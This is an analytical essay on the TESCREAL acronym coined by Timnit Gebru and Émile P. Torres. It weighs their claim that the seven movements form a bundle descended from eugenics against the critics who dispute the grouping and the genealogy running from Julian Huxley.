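# Critics of the TESCREAL label and of its claimed descent from eugenics

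## What do Gebru and Torres claim, and who disputes it?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven intellectual movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, historian and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, introduced the term in 2023. They use it to explain why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. They argue that much of the motive comes from beliefs these movements developed, and that those beliefs grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.

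That account contains four claims, some of which could be true without the others: the movements are historically linked, they share a doctrine, they descend from eugenics, and what they defend today is itself eugenics. The first two are the usual support for the bundle claim, which is that the seven are connected closely enough to study and criticise together. The descent claim is that the seven grew historically out of Anglo-American eugenics. Neither the bundle claim nor the descent claim establishes what anyone believes now, because a movement can descend from eugenics without holding eugenicist views, and can also come to those views independently.

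### The seven movements

Transhumanists think people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds to become posthuman, meaning biological or digital beings with capacities far beyond those of present humans. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organised movement didn't appear until the late 1980s. Its best-known academic figure is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's work for general readers.

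In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the group and treats the next three letters as variations on it. The first organised form of transhumanism was extropianism, a libertarian strain that formed around the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. "Extropy" is meant as the opposite of entropy, with intelligence and order growing without limit. Singularitarians, whose name dates from 1991, expect a moment called the Singularity, when self-improving AI makes technological change too fast for humans to comprehend. Ray Kurzweil predicted in his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that this would happen in 2045. Ben Goertzel, who also popularised the term AGI, set out modern cosmism in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He expects uploaded minds and sentient machines to spread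 beyond Earth and re-engineer the universe. The Russian Cosmists of the late nineteenth century are distant forerunners.

The remaining three are less obviously about posthumans. Rationalism here means the community that formed around LessWrong, a blog Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, rather than the philosophical tradition associated with Descartes. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and guarding against cognitive biases. Many of them concluded that making powerful AI turn out well is among the most important problems in the world. Effective Altruism developed around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and took institutional form in 2011 with the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Effective altruists use evidence and explicit calculation to do the most good with limited resources, and at first they worked mainly on global poverty.

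Longtermism emerged from Effective Altruism in the late 2010s, with MacAskill again a leading figure. Longtermists hold that shaping the far future matters more than almost anything one can do for people alive today, because most people who will ever exist may live then. Bostrom had already estimated that the accessible universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. By this estimate, cutting the risk of losing that future by one part in a trillion has an expected gain of 10^46 lives, so many that the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty would count for very little in comparison.

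### How the label arose

At a public event in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled approaching Torres about a paper on how eugenic thinking influenced the AGI movement. The drafting kept slowing down because they had to name so many movements. Torres said that to introduce Bostrom alone, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, anticipated the Singularity, was a close colleague of Goertzel, had strong ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Torres proposed the acronym to save space.

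The abbreviation soon gave rise to "TESCREALism", for the whole, and "TESCREAList", for a person. The -ism suggests a common creed more strongly than the abbreviation does. Torres set the idea out in a Twitter thread in March 2023 and at greater length in the *Truthdig* article that June. By then several newspapers had used the word, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

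Torres has since written *TESCREAL*, an entry on the term for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s and gives it two roots, twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. The title of the 2024 paper mentions only eugenics.

### Two waves of eugenics

The paper's history of eugenics starts with Francis Galton, who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that talent is inherited and that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a more gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. First-wave eugenicists focused on reproduction, either encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children (positive eugenics) or stopping the supposedly unfit from having any (negative eugenics). California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template.

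What Gebru and Torres call the second wave relies on genetic engineering instead of selective breeding. Selective breeding takes many generations to change how common a trait is in a population, while genetic engineering could, at least in theory, change a person or their children within a single generation. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, dates the second-wave eugenicists to the 1990s, though Torres places the technological stimulus in the 1970s. The second wave also does not rely on state coercion. Torres classes transhumanism as liberal eugenics, the view that parents may freely choose their children's genetic traits, but adds that such a programme would probably restrict freedom in practice.

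Transhumanism links the two waves of eugenics. Some first-wave eugenicists, including Huxley, wanted to go beyond perfecting human beings and transcend humanity altogether, and late in the twentieth century transhumanists sought to do this with the new technologies. People who favour genetic enhancement today generally say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of Galton's followers, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. Their term "second wave" favours their conclusion, however, because anyone who accepts it as a description of enhancement has already accepted that enhancement is a form of eugenics.

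### Why they group the seven

In June 2023 Torres justified the grouping mainly by arguing that each movement arose from earlier ones, that the same people shaped several of them, and that their communities had always overlapped. Torres compared the result to "suburban sprawl", in which towns run together without clear borders. Torres also cited the movements' links to eugenics, their members' conviction that they are saving the world, and their enormous influence.

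According to Jaiswal, the 2024 paper has a tidier list of four shared properties. It combines common ancestry and overlapping communities into one property. It replaces the conviction of saving the world with eschatology, meaning beliefs about the ultimate fate of humanity. On this view, all seven movements include a paradise and an apocalypse, and AGI could bring about either. Discriminatory attitudes, which the article had treated largely under eugenics, are now a separate property. The remaining property is influence, now listed together with the movements' variants.

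The evidence under these headings is uneven. The evidence of overlap is strong for leading figures, most obviously in Bostrom's career. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite, among other things, a message Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologised for the slur in the message, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim. Gebru and Torres also call Charles Murray's work on race and IQ scientific racism, and cite leading figures' approving references to him. Another example is a scoring system for community members, tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism, that deducted points for an IQ below 120. These examples are real, but they concern particular people and one trial, and how well they represent seven movements depends on how typical they are.

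There is financial evidence for the claim of influence. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, along with Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to Effective Altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. These payments establish who helped build the laboratories but are weaker evidence of why they did so, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

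Ancestry appears in both lists as a reason for grouping the seven ideologies, so the claim that they form a bundle depends partly on the claim that they descend from eugenics. But if the overlap of people and ideas is as extensive as Torres says, it could justify the grouping even if Gebru and Torres lost the argument about Galton.

The Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later as anyone "linked to more than one". The second, much broader definition covers Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Bankman-Fried and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It would presumably also cover someone who donates to malaria charities and reads LessWrong.

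### What they conclude about AGI

Gebru and Torres recommend that people stop trying to build AGI. Engineers establish that a system is safe by testing it against the job it is supposed to do, but AGI has no such job. OpenAI's charter describes systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", other researchers define the goal quite differently, and none of the definitions specifies what to test. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped". One example they give is Galactica, which Meta advertised for summarising papers and solving mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew it after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

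Gebru and Torres add three complaints about the race to build artificial general intelligence in practice. Very general systems use a great deal of energy and need datasets too large for anyone to check. Describing the systems as human-like draws attention away from the firms and from workers such as the Kenyans who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. Talk of extinction lets a company present itself as a guardian of safety while it keeps building the technology it warns about. Gebru and Torres group people who expect doom with people who want to accelerate AI development, because both take seriously the idea that AI could create a paradise. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

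This argument does not depend on eugenics, because a reader who rejected the whole history could still think that a machine meant to do everything cannot be tested. Gebru and Torres use the history to explain why people want such a machine and why, in their view, the harm falls on the groups it does. In their summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they say that the motive for AGI is rooted in eugenics and that "as a result" racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. This is a causal claim, so it needs stronger evidence than a claim of resemblance would. They do not apply it to everyone who works on AGI, and accept that many of those people hold none of these views.

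### Who accepts the account, and who disputes it

Some scholars now treat the descent claim as settled. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that only eight of the 2,182 papers on AI safety mentioned race. They cite Gebru and Torres for the view that much of the AI safety movement has its intellectual origins in first-wave eugenics, and they infer that the neglect of anti-Blackness is a feature of those origins rather than an accident. Their counts do not depend on the descent claim, but their explanation does, and they adopt the claim without testing it. They also apply it to AI safety research in general, whereas Gebru and Torres's 2024 *First Monday* paper was chiefly about the drive to build AGI. Other work simply cites that paper, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) does.

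Critics of the label include both members of the movements it covers and outsiders. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to Effective Altruism, doubts that the label is informative. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, a Rationalist, rejects the grouping. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, transhumanists of the left, also reject the label, though they share some of Gebru and Torres's hostility to the technology elite. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who belongs to none of the seven movements, considers Gebru and Torres's account polemical. Danyl McLauchlan, a New Zealand writer who discussed the acronym on RNZ, the country's public radio, thinks it fits some of the people it covers but not the effective altruists. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is often grouped with these critics, but he defends the billionaires'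 ambitions and does not dispute the grouping.

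## Do the seven movements form one group?

The claim that the seven movements form one bundle can mean three things. It can mean that the same people, organisations and funders are involved in many of them, that the movements share a doctrine, or that there is a category of people, "TESCREALists", to which any individual either belongs or doesn't. Critics mostly attack the claims about a shared doctrine and a category of people, while Torres's best evidence is for the network of people, organisations and funders.

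### The network

Torres's long reply to critics, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* (2026), published in Torres's newsletter and on LessWrong, adds institutional ties to the evidence of overlapping careers. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute employed Goertzel, the cosmist. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term AGI to him, later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

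Outsiders can accept that the movements overlap without accepting that they share a creed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, describes the TESCREAL movements as "distinct but overlapping communities" whose ideas gave rise to alignment research.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked on the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy* in December 2024 that he had never met a cosmist, though apparently he was great friends with them. If cosmists were a living community around LessWrong, Habryka would have met some. But Torres's argument doesn't require such a community. Torres includes cosmism largely because of Goertzel, whose picture of the future Torres finds nearly identical to the longtermists'. Torres also grants that few people still call themselves Extropians. The seven names therefore cover very different things, from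 a large community with its own charities to a philosophy with one main author.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Brennan, a Rationalist writer, begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and Andreessen's disagreement about AI rests on shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects a general AI to wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

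Brennan compares this with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting and the same laws to apply to everyone. We call that shared background "liberal democracy", and Brennan allows that "TESCREALism" could similarly name a shared background for outsiders confused by Silicon Valley.

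That is a large concession. The last assumption on the list contains a "should", so it is close to what Torres calls posthuman eschatology, the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Brennan has since claimed less common ground. In *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), a report by Religion News Service (RNS), Brennan objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world only as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Someone who expects AI to be like the internet probably doesn't expect the future to get very strange very quickly. But in the same interview Brennan says that Rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar, and compares them to Lutherans, who most hate a different kind of Lutheran.

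In the *Asterisk* essay, Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. According to Brennan, Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds the rest, when many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Torres answered this in a FAQ published at about the same time, saying they had never claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the acronym's letters is a TESCREAList, and that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare would not count.

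The answer is clear, but Torres hasn't always written consistently with it. The 2023 Truthdig article extended the word to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Torres's *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls Effective Altruism as a whole "a dangerous cult". This isn't a contradiction, since a movement could be a cult without every member being a TESCREAList, but a careful reader could still come away thinking that Torres condemns all of them.

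### Thought experiments read as plans

Brennan's other main charge is about how Torres infers what these people would do from what they write. Torres objects to Bostrom's argument that a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs the certain deaths of many living people, and to Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Torres also objects to effective altruists who argue that it might be right to work for an "evil" organisation and give away the salary.

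Brennan replies that Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant cases. Philosophers ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire because they want to find where our intuitions conflict with our principles. Outside the classroom they mostly ignore the results, as Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found when they studied how ethicists behave. Effective altruists and Rationalists do act on some of their conclusions, and Brennan admits that this is the danger.

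But Brennan finds little evidence that they have acted on these particular ones. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs. Torres's example of an evil employer is the trading firm Jane Street, which Brennan considers useless at worst. Bankman-Fried worked there before committing his fraud, which effective altruists condemned. Philosophers in these circles do discuss "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs any ordinary harm, but generally treat it as a paradox to escape. People who reorganise their lives around AI risk mostly think that advanced AI is coming soon, so they aren't relying on one-in-a-billion odds. Brennan therefore thinks much of the quarrel is about facts, since whether AI deserves more attention than climate change depends on whether it might kill everyone within thirty years.

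Members call refusing to follow an argument past a certain point "getting off the crazy train", and they differ on where to stop. Some accept the case for worrying about AI but deny that a larger, worse-off population could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. This variety is evidence against the idea that everyone acts on a single doctrine. It doesn't fully answer Torres, because Brennan concedes that nobody has found a principled place to stop, and good behaviour so far is limited evidence of what people would do with much more power.

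Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's politics. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan answers that for most of history only half of children lived to fifteen, compared with 96% today. This has no bearing on whether the seven movements belong together, though it may be a good reply to Torres on technology.

### Condemning by grouping

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023), thinks it is illegitimate to attack the movements by grouping them, because a critic could discredit anything by putting it in a set with some terrible things. The blogger imagines a critic who has no useful argument against democracy and so invents "Demotism", a family of ideologies based on rule by the people that includes fascism, communism and democracy. The critic then argues that because Demotism has killed millions, we shouldn't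 risk democracy. Someone could discredit moderate Muslims in the same way by grouping them with ISIS.

At least one writer, Dave Troy, has used TESCREAL this way. In May 2023 he argued in *The Washington Spectator* that the bundle was aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda, partly because of cosmism, which he linked to Russian nationalism. Bentham's Bulldog knew of no effective altruist, Rationalist or transhumanist who supported Putin, but grouping all seven movements under one name extends a charge against cosmists to effective altruists who buy malaria nets.

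The Demotism argument defeats that inference, but it doesn't show that the grouping is arbitrary. That depends on the reasons for grouping the movements. One reason is that they are influential in the AI industry, and Bentham's Bulldog has a good reply, which is that Democratic politics are influential there too and nobody adds them to the bundle. The reply to another reason, that the movements overlap, is weaker. Historians rightly study the civil rights, student and anti-war movements of the 1960s together because many of the same people were in them. They would go wrong only if they blamed one movement for another's faults.

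Critics of the TESCREAL label can also make claims about intellectual descent. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's complaints about millenarianism to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Those complaints could be sound even if the post is right about their origins.

Danyl McLauchlan objects more narrowly. He told RNZ in 2024 that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists, who generally want to help the poor, are astounded to find themselves included in a malevolent eugenics conspiracy. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in June 2023, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Torres calls the charge "risible", saying that the term describes which ideologies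 produced a worldview and that Hughes and Sennesh had only a few social media posts as evidence. Torres is right that the account doesn't require a conspiracy. The objection about mutually exclusive tenets is more serious, and Torres's answer to it depends on who counts as a TESCREAList.

### Applying Torres's condition to four people

In the 2026 reply, Torres makes posthuman eschatology a necessary condition for being a TESCREAList, so anyone who doesn't think we ought to create posthumans is not one. Torres presents this as their own interpretation and says Gebru's may differ.

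Yudkowsky meets the condition. He wants to stop all work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but according to Torres, he would like it built once researchers can give it human values, so that people could become digital posthumans. Guillaume Verdon also meets the condition. He is the leading figure in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Torres reports that Verdon would accept machines replacing humanity as long as they were conscious and spread through the universe.

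Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing extreme suffering, does not meet the condition, at least for digital posthumans. Bentham's Bulldog describes him as strongly opposed both to creating digital consciousness and to colonising space. Yet he has close ties to the network. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that six of the seven references in a 2011 piece of his were to people associated with transhumanism and Effective Altruism, and that both people he thanked by name were too. Someone who gives to malaria charities also does not meet the condition, unless they separately hold the required views about posthumans.

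The class of TESCREALists therefore differs from the membership of the seven movements. It includes Verdon, whose movement isn't in the acronym, and excludes Tomasik, who has been close to two that are. This makes Torres's position more defensible, and Tomasik is no longer a counterexample. But it also makes Torres's claim that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future" less informative. If a person must want posthumans to count as a TESCREAList, much of that agreement follows from the definition and doesn't show how many Rationalists or effective altruists hold the view.

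Meeting a necessary condition also isn't enough to place someone in the group, though failing it is enough to exclude them. At one point Torres adds that TESCREALists hope to reach posthumanity by creating "an artificial God". That stricter test would exclude a transhumanist who wants genetic enhancement and long life but no superintelligence, even though transhumanism is supposed to be the group's backbone.

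### Doomers and accelerationists

Many people find it absurd to group Yudkowsky with Verdon, since Yudkowsky wants to ban the development of superintelligence and Verdon wants to speed it up. Torres calls their worldviews "identical twins" except for one significant difference, which is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to adopt human values so that people like him survive into the utopia. Torres attributes their other disagreements to what Freud called the narcissism of small differences, the tendency of similar people to fight over the little that divides them. Torres told RNS that family disputes like this one can be vicious, but that the people involved have almost everything else in common.

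Torres also argues that both men favour human extinction. The best evidence about Yudkowsky is a podcast remark that he would accept the trade "if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way" to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Brennan told RNS that Yudkowsky is among the most profoundly anti-death people they have ever met. The dispute is partly about personal identity. If a digital copy with your memories and personality is still you, a world of uploads need not be one in which everyone has died. Torres doesn't think the copy would be you. This disagreement doesn't account for the podcast remark, which concerned losing everyone, but Yudkowsky was describing a forced choice, not what he hopes will happen.

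To show how small the differences are, Torres imagines a wall map of ideologies, six feet by four. Up close the seven occupy distinct places, but from across the room they merge, while Gebru and Torres are more than five feet away from them. These distances depend on what the map plots. Yudkowsky and Verdon are neighbours on a map of hopes for the distant future. A legislator would find it more useful to map views on whether anyone should be building superintelligence now, and on that map Yudkowsky is much nearer to Torres, who also wants the work to stop, than to Verdon.

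Scholars who use the label can overlook this. Silva and Oduro write that fear of apocalypse has not stopped "members of the TESCREAL bundle" from developing AGI and instead drives them to build it first. That may be true of some laboratories, but it is wrong about Yudkowsky. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) offers a different grouping, based on the belief that technology is the best way to solve social problems. It counts e/acc and transhumanism as expressions of that belief, but treats longtermism as a possible reason either to build AGI or to criticise the attempt.

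### Does the AI race need all seven to explain it?

Torres argues that the seven ideologies belong together, even if they conflict with one another, because a full explanation of the race to superintelligence has to mention all of them. Torres includes longtermism, for example, because it supplied the moral case for filling the universe with digital people, and Effective Altruism because nobody can understand longtermism without it.

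Seth Lazar told RNS that the account is polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres has since challenged him to tell the story of the race to build AGI without the seven movements. This doesn't quite answer Lazar, who objects to what Torres leaves out and could accept that all seven belong in the story. Torres does count profit among the motives, but as a later addition. In a passage that Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes, they write that building AGI was at first about utopia.

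The seven movements could all be necessary to the story, as Torres claims, without forming one group. A full explanation of the First World War must include both Serbian nationalism and German naval policy, which were not one movement. Critics who independently reached a similar view give Torres better support. The astrophysicist Adam Becker described an "ideology of technological salvation" in Silicon Valley before he knew of the acronym, and the writer Douglas Rushkoff calls much the same outlook "The Mindset". Their agreement is evidence that the outlook exists, but someone can accept either term without accepting that these seven movements are its parts.

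### How common is the worldview?

Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and says many don't use the word because the view is too ordinary there to need a name. This explanation makes the claim hard to test, because people who never call themselves transhumanists no longer count as evidence against it. One LessWrong commenter guessed that transhumanists make up 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley and under 20% of employees at technology companies, but Torres doesn't offer a count either. Brennan notes that many people working on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

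Torres also argues step by step that a transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity, that someone who believes in the Singularity probably expects digital posthumans to colonise space, and that someone who expects this probably wants to bring it about through superintelligence. The uncertainty grows with each step. If each step held for 80% of the people who had taken the one before, only about half of these transhumanists would take all three.

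Surveys could settle some of this. Bentham's Bulldog reports that 72% of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left, which is evidence against Troy's picture of a rightward turn, at least among them. But the figure dates from 2023 or earlier, and political affiliation is a poor guide to whether someone thinks we ought to create posthumans. Surveys should ask what R.U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, asked Torres in an interview for the magazine *Mindplex*, which is whether many people accept the whole bundle. He planned to poll the magazine's readers and veterans of the transhumanist scene. A poll like that would be more informative if it also asked effective altruists and Rationalists about each belief separately.

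### A term of abuse?

Some critics complain that TESCREAL is a slur. Torres concedes that this "isn't entirely inaccurate", because they and Gebru introduced the term for people they consider dangerous and "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)". A LessWrong commenter answered that this reason makes the complaint entirely accurate. The commenter also pointed out that the post gives plenty of sources for what these people believe about the future but none for the accusations of racism and sexism. The 2024 paper does give sources for those accusations, but they concern particular people.

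Torres adds that people may reasonably dislike the name, but that they are still TESCREALists. The commenter replied that you could say that about any slur. Torres has a point, though, because a hostile word can be accurate. "Kleptocrat", for example, is an insult that correctly describes some rulers. But anyone who uses a hostile word needs evidence for the condemnation as well as for the description, and wanting to create posthumans doesn't by itself make anyone a racist.

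Torres attributes some of the resistance to politics, since people in Silicon Valley who think Gebru and Torres are too "woke" won't want to cite them. That may explain why some people avoid the term, but it doesn't answer the arguments others make against it. Lazar, by contrast, told RNS that scholars have engaged little with the idea because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the term is new and its use is growing, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and powerful. Torres now campaigns against the movement as well as studying it, and announces in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that they are founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

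Other LessWrong readers asked why Torres doesn't use a plainer word. Torres rejected "posthumanist", which already means something else in the humanities, and conceded that TESCREAL is a strange term that needs explaining. Another commenter proposed "transhumanist". That word comes close to naming the belief in Torres's condition, and nobody would call someone a transhumanist merely for buying malaria nets. But it would leave out the genealogy, which Torres gives as one of the main reasons for the acronym.

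## Does the history run from eugenics to these movements?

Torres traces a line of descent from the British eugenicists through Julian Huxley and the Extropians to the later movements. Most of it is easy to document. But its strongest connection to eugenics is at the start, in Huxley, and leading transhumanists deny the next link, from Huxley to the Extropians. Effective Altruism raises a separate difficulty because it also has origins outside transhumanism.

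| Link | What connects the two | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British eugenics to Huxley's transhumanism | A person and an institution. Huxley was a fellow of the Eugenics Society from 1925 and its president from 1959 to 1962. | Beyond dispute |
| Huxley to the Extropians (1988) | A word, some similar ideas and a few books. | Indirect and disputed |
| Extropians to singularitarians | People. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement, and an Extropian coined "singularitarian". | Strong |
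| Singularitarians to Rationalists | A person. Yudkowsky had his Singularity Institute, with money from Thiel, before he founded LessWrong. | Strong |
| Transhumanists and Rationalists to Effective Altruism | People and shared offices in Oxford. | Strong for contact, weaker for parentage |
| Effective Altruism to longtermism | People, ideas and institutions, with MacAskill a leader of both. | Strong |

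Cosmism has older roots in Russia and is connected to this line indirectly, through Goertzel. Thiel's money is the least informative connection in the table. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that a donation from Thiel to the Red Cross wouldn't make its staff bad people.

### What Huxley meant by transhumanism

Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first Director-General of UNESCO, promoted eugenics for most of his career. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1927 he and four colleagues wrote to the members of Britain's Genetical Society asking them to support the Eugenics Society. He still supported eugenics when he published his essay "Transhumanism" in 1957, and he became the Eugenics Society's president two years later.

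Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes in detail how Huxley came to use the term. Huxley had wanted a new belief system for the future since the 1910s, and had tried calling it "scientific humanism" and then "evolutionary humanism". In February 1951 he took a word from T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and wrote in his private notes, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the term in a public lecture that April, and the 1957 essay brought it to a wider audience.

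Huxley believed that evolution had passed through an inorganic and an organic phase and had entered a human one, in which people had to direct it themselves. Dunér shows that he wanted more than social and cultural progress, which some scholars think was his main interest. Although the essay describes transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", in the same passage Huxley looks forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. Elsewhere he proposed changing human biology, and even imagined superhumans or perhaps a new species.

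He expected to get there largely by controlling reproduction. In the 1920s he supported segregating and sterilising people he considered "feebleminded", and wanted society or the state to control who could have children. In the 1930s he came to think that much of the older eugenics rested on class prejudice, and that a serious eugenic programme could begin only when everyone had equal living conditions and opportunities. Later he proposed artificial insemination with sperm from selected donors. But he never stopped arguing that people he called "genetically defective" should be discouraged from having children. In 1936 he wrote that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future", a phrase he used for transhumanism fifteen years later.

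The theologian Oliver Dürr, writing in Seen and Unseen, calls Huxley the intellectual father of transhumanism. That is true of the first transhumanism, but whether it is true of today's movement depends on what later transhumanists learned from him.

### Did the Extropians get it from Huxley?

Max More denies that modern transhumanism came from Julian Huxley. He says that he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, that Huxley's use of the word came to light only years later, and that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophical position. Natasha Vita-More, who wrote *The Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983, calls the supposed connection a "misconception". The historian Elise Bohan, relying on both More and Vita-More, calls it an error.

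More could have invented the word independently. The French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937 and the Canadian author W. D. Lighthall used the English word in 1940, and nobody has shown that Huxley knew of either. But Dunér finds that More could easily have come across Huxley's name when he was writing. In 1990 More published a list of books that he thought embodied Extropian ideas, and one of them, Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". In 1991 More's magazine *Extropy* printed a glossary that credited Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism". The glossary's 1993 revision credited nobody with "transhuman". More may not have read Huxley's essay, but it is hard to believe that the movement learned of Huxley only years after 1990.

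The word could also have reached More through other writers. D. S. Halacy took up Huxley's idea of the transhuman in *Cyborg* (1965). The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, read Halacy's book and later wrote *Are You a Transhuman?*, which More reviewed favourably in 1989. More could plausibly have picked up the word and the hope of improving on the human body this way, but that doesn't show he took anything from Huxley's eugenics.

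Dunér considers two reasons why the new transhumanists said so little about Huxley. Huxley's eugenics had become an embarrassment by the 1970s, and people who believed they were starting something unprecedented had little interest in predecessors. Max More had even changed his surname from O'Connor, partly because he thought Ireland suggested backwardness. Dunér doesn't accuse More of hiding his sources and allows that he may have invented transhumanism independently.

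### What carried over

Even if More owed nothing directly to Huxley, their ideas could have a common source. Both thought that human beings were an unfinished product of evolution, that science should let them direct the next stage, and that people needed a new outlook to replace religion. In the 1960s, Huxley described life as following an "anti-entropic" course, and More built his philosophy on extropy, the opposite of entropy. Dunér finds the similarities "at times uncanny", but warns that similarity doesn't establish influence.

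Dunér is just as cautious about the intellectual ancestors that transhumanists prefer. Bostrom emphasises the movement's roots in rational humanism, and More once proposed a new calendar starting in 1620, when Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*. Dunér answers that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to reorganise society and could not have seen humanity as an unfinished biological species. That idea required Darwin and experimental biology, and many of the British biologists who developed it between the wars were eugenicists. This supports Torres's argument by placing the beginnings of transhumanist thought among people like Huxley and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, regardless of what More had read. More's 1991 glossary also included Haldane's word "ectogenesis", for growing babies in artificial wombs, without crediting him.

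But the Extropians also changed much of Huxley's thinking. Huxley thought mainly about the species, admired scientific planning, and didn't believe everyone should be free to choose any enhancement they liked. The Extropians cared about the individual. They rejected central control, hoped to live forever, and claimed a right to alter one's own body, which they called "morphological freedom". The historian Alison Bashford thinks the only real difference between Huxley and his successors is the place they give the individual.

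Dunér also finds that Huxley, unlike later transhumanists, never imagined a posthuman future without organic life. The later transhumanists were influenced by cybernetics and by writers such as Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote in 1962 that the tool we had invented was our successor. So Huxley may help to explain why people want to go beyond the human species, but the idea of doing so by building a mind without a body, which bears directly on AGI, came from elsewhere.

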